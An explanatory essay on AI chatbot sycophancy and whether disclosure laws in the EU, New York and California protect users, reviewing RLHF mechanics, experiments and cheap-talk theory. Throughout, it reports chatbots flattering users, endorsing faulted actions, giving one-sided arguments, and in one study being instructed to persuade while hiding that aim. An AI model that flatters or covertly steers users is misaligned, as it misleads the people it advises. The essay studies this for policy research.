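# Why disclosure rules may fail to protect users from agreeable AI advisers

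## Conflicted advisers, agreeable chatbots and the rules that require disclosure

Disclosure rules require advisers to tell people something about the source of the advice, such as that the adviser earns a commission or is a machine. Regulators of finance and medicine have long relied on such rules, and the European Union, New York and California now have them for chatbots.

People increasingly use chatbots as advisers. *Ask Don't Tell*, an article from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes consumers asking large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for advice on important decisions about health, relationships, careers and wellbeing. These systems tend to agree with whoever is asking. Whether a disclosure notice can protect users depends on why the systems agree and what information the notice contains.

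### Conflicts of interest and the appeal of disclosure

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) defines a conflict of interest as a clash between a person's professional responsibilities and their own interests, which are often material but can also involve power or status. Suppose a client has $50,000 to invest. One fund pays the financial adviser a 3 per cent commission, while a similar fund with lower charges pays the adviser nothing. The adviser's responsibility to the client favours the cheaper fund, but recommending the other one would earn the adviser $1,500. Many advisers would recommend the cheaper fund anyway. They would still have a conflict of interest, because it lies in the incentives, whatever they recommend.

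The same structure appears well beyond personal finance. Loewenstein and colleagues mention the accounting firms that audited Enron and WorldCom while selling them lucrative consulting services, which an unfavourable audit could have put at risk. They also mention the agencies that rated mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis, whose customers were the firms issuing the bonds, and the physicians who take payments from makers of drugs and medical devices. Lawmakers have tried various remedies, including separating auditing from consulting. But Loewenstein and colleagues observe that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest "include, or are limited to, disclosure."

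Disclosure is appealing partly because adding a sentence to a form costs far less than changing how advisers are paid. It also preserves choice, since a client who learns of the commission can still buy the fund. And because the commission stays lawful, the business doesn't have to change, so the industry has less reason to fight a disclosure rule than a ban.

Disclosure also has a respectable theory behind it. A rational client who knows about the commission can give the advice less weight because its source may be biased. Advisers who foresee this, and who want clients to listen to them, then have a reason to avoid conflicts or to offer credible assurances that they have dealt with them. Loewenstein and colleagues report that in earlier research on health and safety warnings, any benefits came mostly from changes in the behaviour of the firms that had to disclose. They regard disclosure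 as desirable in itself because people deserve accurate information, but their own experiments made them doubt that it protects inexperienced recipients. They warn against letting it replace stronger measures, such as removing the conflict.

### How training on human ratings produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, flatter or validate users even when they are wrong. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that their sister is being unreasonable about an unpaid loan. A useful reply might ask what the two had agreed, while a sycophantic one would tell the user they are right.

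The standard explanation starts with how developers turn a language model into an assistant. They first train the model to predict text, then tune it with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers collect a very large number of these choices.
2. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each reply a score *r*, and in the usual formula the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The bigger the gap between the scores, the more lopsided the predicted choice.
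3. Developers adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the original model.

Sycophancy enters at the rating stage, because raters often cannot check whether advice is sound and enjoy reading replies that take their side. If raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good replies 60 per cent of the time, the formula gives agreement a score advantage of about 0.4 (the natural logarithm of 60/40). The adjustment stage then pushes the assistant to agree wherever that raises its score, so a mild preference among raters can become a steady habit in the product, even if nobody intended it.

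The assumption about raters is plausible. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which users preferred sycophantic systems to ones that challenged them, and notes that confirmation bias can keep people from noticing the sycophancy. A California Legislature analysis of AB 1064, a 2025 chatbot bill, gives a similar explanation, describing sycophancy as a tendency to appease users and tracing it to reinforcement in training.

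How much a system agrees also depends on how the user talks to it. The AISI researchers wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medical topics, then rewrote each one as an assertion with the same content. They gave both versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two other language models grade the replies. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. The scores rose with the user's expressed confidence, from a plain statement through "I believe" to "I am convinced", and first-person phrasing also raised them. If this carries over to ordinary use, the people who most need contradicting are the least likely to be contradicted. It may not carry over, because the prompts were synthetic and each exchange lasted a single turn.

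In the same study, GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than the two newer models, which AISI takes as a sign that developers may have trained against the tendency. Sycophancy results from how a company builds its system, so one possible remedy is to build it differently.

### Two sources of agreeable advice

A financial adviser with a conflict of interest gains from the sale, but no one has to gain from bad advice for a chatbot to learn to agree with users from human ratings. A charity could train such a chatbot, give it away without advertising, and still end up with a flatterer because the raters' approval was a poor measure of good advice. This defect in the training method can harm users as much as a conflict of interest, but it is not one in the ordinary sense.

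A company that sells chatbot subscriptions gains when users renew, and one that sells advertising gains when they stay longer and come back more often. If users like agreement, such a company has a reason to leave sycophancy in place, or to train its system directly on signs of engagement. This is a conflict of interest as Loewenstein and colleagues use the term, except that the company has the conflict while its software gives the advice.

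The same thumbs-up data can serve a company that wants better answers and one that wants longer sessions, and a user who reads a flattering reply can't tell which aim shaped it. An adviser can disclose a commission, which tells the client which way the advice is likely to lean and roughly how strongly. But a company whose chatbot learned from ratings to agree with users can disclose only that tendency, and the direction of the bias changes with each user's opinions.

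Advertising inside the conversation is the closest equivalent to the old commission, and by late 2026 it had become a subject of legislation. California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, regulates companion chatbots that children use. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using OpenAI's ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported the law. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 operators may not use personal information from the chat to target advertising at a child. They may still base advertisements on the child's age, approximate location and device, or on an interest in goods that the child has expressed during the session, but they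 must label each advertisement clearly. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from soliciting gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

The limits have gaps even for children. The restriction on advertising within a chat does not cover product recommendations that the user explicitly requests, which are the ones a commission would influence. Adults benefit only if an operator chooses to treat every user as a child instead of determining ages. Otherwise an operator may put advertisements into an adult's conversation, and SB 1119 does not require it to label them.

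### Three kinds of notice

An **identity disclosure** tells users only that they are dealing with an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues used the sentence "This chatbot is AI, not human" in a banner above a chat window.

A **sycophancy warning** describes how the system tends to behave. In the same experiment, the warning read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A longer version added that this behavior harms people's relationships and wellbeing.

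An **intent disclosure** states what the operator has set the system up to achieve and how the system will do it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested one with a chatbot that argued for particular British policies. Their notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position to defend, the method of persuasion and an order to conceal its aim. A shorter notice might read, "This chatbot has instructions to win your support for this policy and not to tell you so." A bank's might read, "This assistant has instructions to recommend our own savings accounts first."

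A sycophancy warning suits agreement that comes from training, where the company has only a tendency to report. An intent disclosure is suited to cases where a company has given its system a commercial or political goal. It helps little when the agreement comes from the ratings used in training, because there is no instruction to flatter that the company could disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a deployer could also misreport its purpose, and they argue for making intent disclosures binding and auditable.

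An identity disclosure addresses neither problem. It helps people who have mistaken a program for a human being, but it gives them no information about bias, because it applies equally to servile and candid chatbots. It also gives operators no reason to improve the advice. Older disclosure rules seem to have done most of their good by encouraging advisers to change their behavior, since an adviser could avoid an embarrassing notice about commissions by giving up the commissions. A chatbot's operator has to disclose that it is a chatbot however good its advice becomes. Trials of all three notices in 2026 produced mixed results, and identity labels did worst.

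### What the laws require

Nearly every notice these laws require of a chatbot is an identity disclosure. The laws differ mainly in which systems they cover and how often the user has to see the notice.

The European rule is the broadest. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarise it, providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people must ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI. The duty covers users of any age, and customer-service bots as well as companions. Users must be told by the first interaction, unless the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The article does not prescribe an interface. For political advertising, the EU requires something closer to disclosure of intent. Under Regulation 2024/900, political advertisements must carry a label and the sponsor's name, and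 if the advertiser used personal data to choose its audience, recipients must also get an explanation of how that audience was selected. The regulation does not govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose it as the better model for them.

New York's rule is narrower and more demanding. The legislature passed it in May 2025 as part of a larger bill, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives its effective date as 5 November 2025. The rule applies to an "AI companion", which under the definition in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify. The definition excludes systems primarily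 designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so a general-purpose assistant could give a great deal of personal advice without being a companion under New York law.

Where the rule does apply, it protects both adults and children. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator to give "a clear and conspicuous notification" that the user is not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and again at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), Assemblymember Alex Bores defended the repetition by arguing that people may know they are talking to an AI and still begin to treat it as human,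 and that a reminder interrupts that process. This argument is better than the usual one because it does not assume that anyone is fooled. However, it concerns emotional attachment, and a user with no attachment can still take bad advice from a system that always agrees.

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give adaptive, human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Eichen and Leong, two specialists at the law firm ZwillGen, expect this definition to capture some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026). The main notice states that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. Operators must give it only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the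 chatbot human, and the law does not specify when or how often. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the chatbot is not human and give a reminder at least every three hours that also suggests a break. Operators must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, but the warning does not specify what makes them unsuitable.

An earlier version of SB 243, considered by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, was stronger than the enacted law. It required a notice to every user at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that. It also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments limited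 the general notice to users who would be misled, kept the three-hour reminders only for known minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters as a result. The enacted law also omits the clause on engagement, which came closer than any other part of the bill to addressing the company's own interest in agreeable advice.

Adam's Law changes the rules for children again. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's special provisions for known minors. It replaces them with a notice that the child is interacting with an AI, written in language suited to a child and repeated periodically during long sessions, but this requirement becomes operative only on 1 July 2027. Read literally, the two statutes leave six months in which California requires no periodic reminder for minors, although the conditional notice for anyone who would be misled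 stays in force. The new notice is another identity disclosure, but the law also limits design, including by requiring reasonable measures against excessive flattery of children. Eichen and Leong mention another chatbot law, passed by Colorado in 2026, which requires publicly available conversational AI services to estimate their users' ages.

New York has gone further in the same direction with a law that bans certain chatbot features rather than requiring disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051 on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators may not provide minors with a chatbot whose outputs "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", among other prohibited features (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9051--B*). The ban also protects every other user until the operator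 has established, through a permitted age check, that the user is not a minor. The law covers almost any generative chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service, so it reaches products that New York's notice rule misses.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite SB 243 and S9051 as examples of legislators considering warning labels, but neither text requires a warning about sycophancy. From January, minors in New York will have legal protection against flattery by chatbots. Once an operator has confirmed by a permitted method that a user is an adult, however, it may let its chatbot flatter them, and the state's notice rule will require at most a reminder that the chatbot is not human.

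## What agreeable AI advice does to the people who take it: experiments

Legislators who restrict flattery by chatbots assume that it harms people, and how much a disclosure rule could achieve depends on the size of that harm. The best-known evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in the *Science* article *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often language models endorse users' actions, then ran three experiments on how such endorsement affects people.

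### How often models take the user's side

The researchers collected replies from 11 models. A preprint of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, lists GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash among them, and dates the tests to between March and August 2025. The main measure was the action endorsement rate. The researchers counted the replies that explicitly endorsed the user's action and divided them by all the replies that explicitly took a position for or against it. They used three sets of prompts:

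- For 3,027 requests for personal advice, they had answers from Reddit users or professional columnists, who endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was 48 per cent higher on average.
- Another 2,000 prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were at fault. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the readers had faulted. The models cleared the author in 51 per cent of cases.
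- The last 6,560 prompts were statements about doing something questionable, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47 per cent of these.

Cheng and colleagues summarise the results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a difference in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed about 87 per cent of the actions in the first set, and the human advisers endorsed 39 per cent.

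The Reddit result is weaker evidence than it looks. The models had to choose between two verdicts, and readers had given the same verdict on every post, so choosing at random would have cleared about half of the posters. The advice requests are better evidence that models favour the user, because the models' replies can be compared with people's answers to the same questions. But the rate excludes replies that took no explicit position, which left only 885 replies to the advice requests for the median model.

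### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on disputes between people, with 2,405 American participants in total. They preregistered all three, recording their plans before collecting data. In two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. Readers had faulted the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the readers. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

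Participants then rated how right or wrong their behaviour had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologise, do something to make the situation better, and change something about themselves so that it would not happen again. The researchers averaged these ratings. The table gives the effect of sycophantic replies compared with critical ones, in scale points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

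| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Researchers often express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, and they usually call 0.2 small. Calculated from the confidence intervals, the live chat's d was roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right and roughly 0.25 for willingness to repair. The second effect is modest, but it came from a single conversation about a real event.

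Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of those who had received critical AI replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic ones. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

The second experiment is directly relevant to identity disclosure. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower. But the label did not significantly alter how much sycophancy changed their view of their own conduct or their willingness to repair the relationship.

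People also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chat, they reported about 8 per cent more trust in the system's competence and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

It is harder to say how much of the effect comes from flattery, because the live-chat experiment compared a supportive version with a critical one. According to the preprint, the sycophantic version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the other had instructions to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may have arisen because the critical version made people less sure they were right. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The experiment also had no group that received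 no reply. The supportive version was realistic in that it endorsed users about as often as commercial systems did.

### Political opinions and repeated use

Experiments on political topics have had similar results. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, others with one that questioned those views, and others with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

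Talking to the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable one made them less so. The validating chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, so those who heard only agreement had little reason to discount it.

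In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of facts and validation. A one-sided selection of facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. Someone on guard against compliments could therefore overlook the one-sided facts that were changing their mind.

These were all brief encounters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week experiment in which they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. They asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations about personal matters on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They also used a language model to remove any validating phrases from the neutral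 version's replies, so comparing it with the sycophantic version is a fairer test of flattery than a comparison with a hostile adviser.

The effects were correspondingly smaller. Compared with the neutral group, people who had used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20). They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but by a smaller margin (d = 0.19). They spent as much time with others as before. Sycophancy had no significant effect on three of the trial's four primary outcomes: intellectual humility, how well people felt others understood them, and whether they rated themselves above the average person. The researchers had registered the measure of social satisfaction as exploratory. Differences of this size would be hard to notice in one person, though Ibrahim and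 colleagues point out that they could add up across hundreds of millions of users.

In a separate study, the same team let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

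### Whether people act on the advice

A changed opinion matters more if people act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which AISI asked 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also made suggestions to the control group, and 59.5 per cent of that group reported following them.

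People were not much more careful when more was at risk. Among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent reported following the advice, and the rate was also above 60 per cent for the most consequential recommendations. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user slightly raised the share who reported following its advice, from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

The advice did little to improve people's well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Within both groups, people who reported following advice also reported greater gains in well-being. This may be because people who were ready to change something were more willing to take advice and more likely to feel better.

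Luettgau and colleagues did not vary sycophancy, so their trial cannot establish whether flattery makes people follow advice. An automated measure of overall sycophancy had no clear relationship with whether people followed the chatbot's advice. When the researchers broke the measure into parts in an unplanned analysis, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice. People were also more likely to act on advice that surprised them, and advice that repeated their own view would seldom do that. These findings rely on participants' own reports of what they did, and the researchers used a filter that removed harmful replies.

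Some evidence suggests that people do not follow AI blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. This finding is less reassuring about sycophantic AI, because a system that selects the best arguments for the user's side may justify its advice well.

### Thirty decisions with an ordinary chatbot

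The main contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), in which the Carnegie Mellon economists Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether talking to a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour. They recruited 1,510 American adults and took 30 decision tasks from other economists' earlier research, so that they could not pick tasks likely to produce a particular answer. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, allocating savings, estimating a tax bill and rating a public policy. Most carried real payments.

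Each participant completed ten tasks. They read each task's description and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger a substantial sum or sending little or nothing. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, to talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or to talk to a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the sycophantic one differed only in having an extra instruction to help the participant feel confident in their leaning and the reasons for it. The conversation lasted about three minutes and opened with a message that stated the participant's leaning.

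The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. In all 30 tasks, it agreed with participants and flattered them more often than not. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and the extra instruction increased that share to 77 per cent.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the gap, in standard deviations, between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the choices of people who had leaned towards a higher choice were 0.11 lower on average, and those of people who had leaned towards a lower one were 0.10 higher. The gap shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even marginal evidence of polarisation.

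The result surprised specialists. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent of them had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement, particularly when the right choice depends on a person's own preferences. But on tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann infer that it raised enough overlooked considerations to outweigh its bias. Someone who already favours a choice has probably thought of the reasons for it, so a few reasons against it can matter more than a larger number in favour.

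They also tested several rival explanations. If people had been reacting against obvious flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap more, but it narrowed the gap less. If the chat had only given people time to think, its content should not have mattered, but the effect weakened as the share of supporting arguments rose. Random noise would not have made people's answers more accurate. The share of supporting arguments predicted the outcome better than flattery did, which fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that one-sided facts change attitudes more than validation does.

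Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. This need not contradict the preferences Cheng and Ibrahim found, because people may like some agreement without wanting more than current products give them. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024.

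### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement arises because the teams used different comparisons, and this explanation has the most evidence behind it. Cheng and colleagues compared supportive advice with critical advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no conversation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, even a chatbot instructed to build people's confidence did not polarise choices compared with no chat. They also point out that Rathje and colleagues found that standard models did not affect political attitudes, but some models instructed to agree or disagree did. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing the explanation on quarrels, in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot neither blamed the other person more nor considered that person's perspective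 less than people who had used a neutral one. But the researchers did not report willingness to apologise, the outcome in Cheng's experiments.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule behind sets of numbers. Those who worked with a GPT model in its default state became more confident between the first round and the third (d = 0.24). Some of the increase could have come from practice, because the figure compares the same people at two points in time.

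The choice of comparison also changes what counts as harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot changed people's choices little compared with no advice, but it moved them away from their first leanings much less than the ordinary chatbot did. For a user who would otherwise have decided alone, sycophancy may only make the advice less helpful than it could have been. Someone who would otherwise have asked a candid friend could lose more.

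The subject of the conversation may also matter. Splitting three dollars with a stranger doesn't require anyone to admit they treated a friend badly, and Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have larger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake. Their moral tasks had similar results to the others, so moral content alone does not explain the difference. Cheng's results don't settle the question either. Sycophancy had larger effects on people who imagined someone else's dispute than on people who discussed their own, but readers had already faulted the person in the imagined disputes. None of these teams gave the same chatbots both kinds of problem and measured the same outcome.

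People's judgements of themselves can change differently from their decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann tested part of this by measuring certainty alongside choices. The ordinary chatbot drew choices towards the middle but made people more certain that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the rest. A researcher who had asked only about certainty might have concluded that the chatbot was entrenching people's views. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further and seems to have reduced errors less, which is worrying in an adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann measured confidence in a decision, though, not whether people thought they had behaved well. Cheng and colleagues did ask about conduct, but they recorded ratings, intentions and letters written during a study. None of these experiments established whether people who discuss a real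 quarrel with an ordinary chatbot later apologise less often than people who discuss it with no one.

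## What a recipient must do for disclosure to work: theory

In most of these experiments, nobody warned participants that the chatbot tended to take their side. Disclosure rules assume that people who know about a bias can allow for it. Economists and cognitive scientists have built mathematical models that describe fairly precisely how knowing about a bias can and can't help.

### How much a biased adviser can communicate

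The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows some fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself doesn't affect either party's payoff and the receiver can't check it, so economists call it cheap talk. In equilibrium, where neither party could do better by changing only their own behaviour, a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's in effect reveals only which of several ranges the fact lies in. The closer their interests are, the more the sender reveals in the most informative equilibrium.

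Suppose an old watch is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100. An appraiser knows the value and wants the client's estimate to be $12 too high. The client wants an accurate estimate and knows about this $12 bias. The appraiser can't credibly give an exact figure in this situation. If the client believed it, the appraiser would add $12. The client would learn to subtract $12, and the appraiser would then add more.

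The appraiser can still be truthful if the message is vaguer. Suppose the appraiser says only whether the watch is worth more or less than $26, and the client estimates the middle of that range, $13 or $63. If the watch is worth $20, the appraiser would like an estimate of $32. That is closer to $13 than to $63, so the appraiser has no reason to lie. The dividing line is $26 because the appraiser of a $26 watch would like an estimate of $38, which is equally far from $13 and $63.

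In this version of the model, each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest possible number of ranges for several biases. On the watch's scale, a bias of $1 allows seven ranges, $4 allows four, $8 allows three and $12 allows two. At $25 or more there is only one range, so the client learns nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people with identical interests can tell each other everything, while talk between people with directly opposed interests is worthless.

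The client in this model already knows the appraiser's incentives, so Cain's doctoral dissertation on disclosure, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes it as a model of a fully disclosed conflict of interest. The model doesn't compare disclosure with secrecy. Loewenstein and colleagues cite it to support the view that disclosure would probably work if everyone were perfectly rational and informed, but some later theory is less encouraging. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) compares disclosing an adviser's bias with hiding it, and finds many scenarios in which both parties do better when the bias stays hidden, partly because a strongly biased adviser can then communicate more precisely.

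*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) models an expert who may have no information. A client who has learned that the expert gains from high estimates will suspect that silence means bad news. If the expert is silent out of ignorance, the client's estimate ends up too low, and when the expert's bias is small, the harm from this error can outweigh the benefit of disclosure. These results show that disclosure can fail even when nobody makes a mistake, but they depend on the details of each model, so they don't establish that it usually does harm.

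### The steps from notice to correction

Real recipients must do more than the models suggest. Cain lists three conditions for disclosure to work: recipients must estimate how far the conflict has influenced the adviser, correct for that influence, and correct any harmful effects of the disclosure itself. They must first see the notice and understand it.

1. **Notice it.** A sentence in the terms of service does nothing for a user who never opens them.
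2. **Understand it.** The recipient has to realise that the notice bears on the advice in front of them, and not only on advisers in general.
3. **Estimate the bias.** This means working out both its direction and its size. Cain calls the problem "extraordinarily difficult", because the answer depends on how tempting a particular adviser finds the money and how seriously that adviser takes professional norms. Most people also think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption, while the research Cain reviews suggests that the bias is more often unconscious. A client who is sure that the adviser is honest may therefore make no allowance at all.
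4. **Correct for it.** People find it hard to disregard a number once they have heard it, even if they know it is wrong.
5. **Suffer no side effect.** The notice must not make the advice worse or harder to refuse. In an experiment in which people valued jars of coins, advisers exaggerated more when recipients knew about the conflict.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the third step. An adviser adds $4 to every valuation. A client who knows this and hears "$24" can subtract $4 to get the true value of $20. If the client learns only that the adviser earns more when estimates are high, the client knows which way to adjust but not how far. Subtracting $1 leaves the estimate $3 too high, while subtracting $10 leaves it $6 too low, which is worse than the $4 error from believing the adviser. Many real disclosures are similarly vague.

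Subtraction also works only if the adviser keeps adding $4 after the disclosure, which a strategic adviser would not do. Language models, however, may keep adding the same amount. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight of them in the sender's position and told each one the true number, the size of its bias and the payoff rule. The models generally stated the true number plus the bias rather than a vague range, so a receiver who has learned the pattern can recover the true number exactly. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

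This is mildly encouraging for intent disclosure, since an operator could in principle state how strongly it has biased its system. But the receiver in the study was a statistical program that had already learned how each model's messages related to the truth. Vagueness would not have helped the models against such a receiver, so the study can't establish what they would do when it did help.

### Why agreement is harder to correct

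A sycophantic chatbot's bias follows the user's opinion, so the user cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Instead, the user must judge how much weight to give the chatbot's agreement.

Suppose 1,000 users are each 60 per cent sure that they are right, and 600 of them are. A candid adviser agrees with 90 per cent of the users who are right and 30 per cent of those who are wrong. A sycophantic adviser also agrees with 90 per cent of the users who are right, but it agrees with 72 per cent of those who are wrong. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any chatbot.

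| | Candid adviser | Sycophantic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are right | 540 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 120 of 400 | 288 of 400 |
| Chance that the user is right, after agreement | 82% | 65% |
| Chance that the user is right, after disagreement | 18% | 35% |

The third row follows from the first two. The candid adviser agrees with 660 users, of whom 540, or 82 per cent, are right. The sycophantic adviser agrees with 828, of whom the same 540, now only 65 per cent, are right. A user who mistakes the sycophantic adviser for a candid one will therefore feel 82 per cent sure when only 65 per cent is justified.

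A perfect warning would correct this, but it would have to be much more informative than the ones in use. The warning that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, that a chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong, is also true of the candid adviser. To get from 82 to 65 per cent, users would need to know roughly how often the system agrees with people who are wrong, and the warnings companies put under the chat window don't include that figure.

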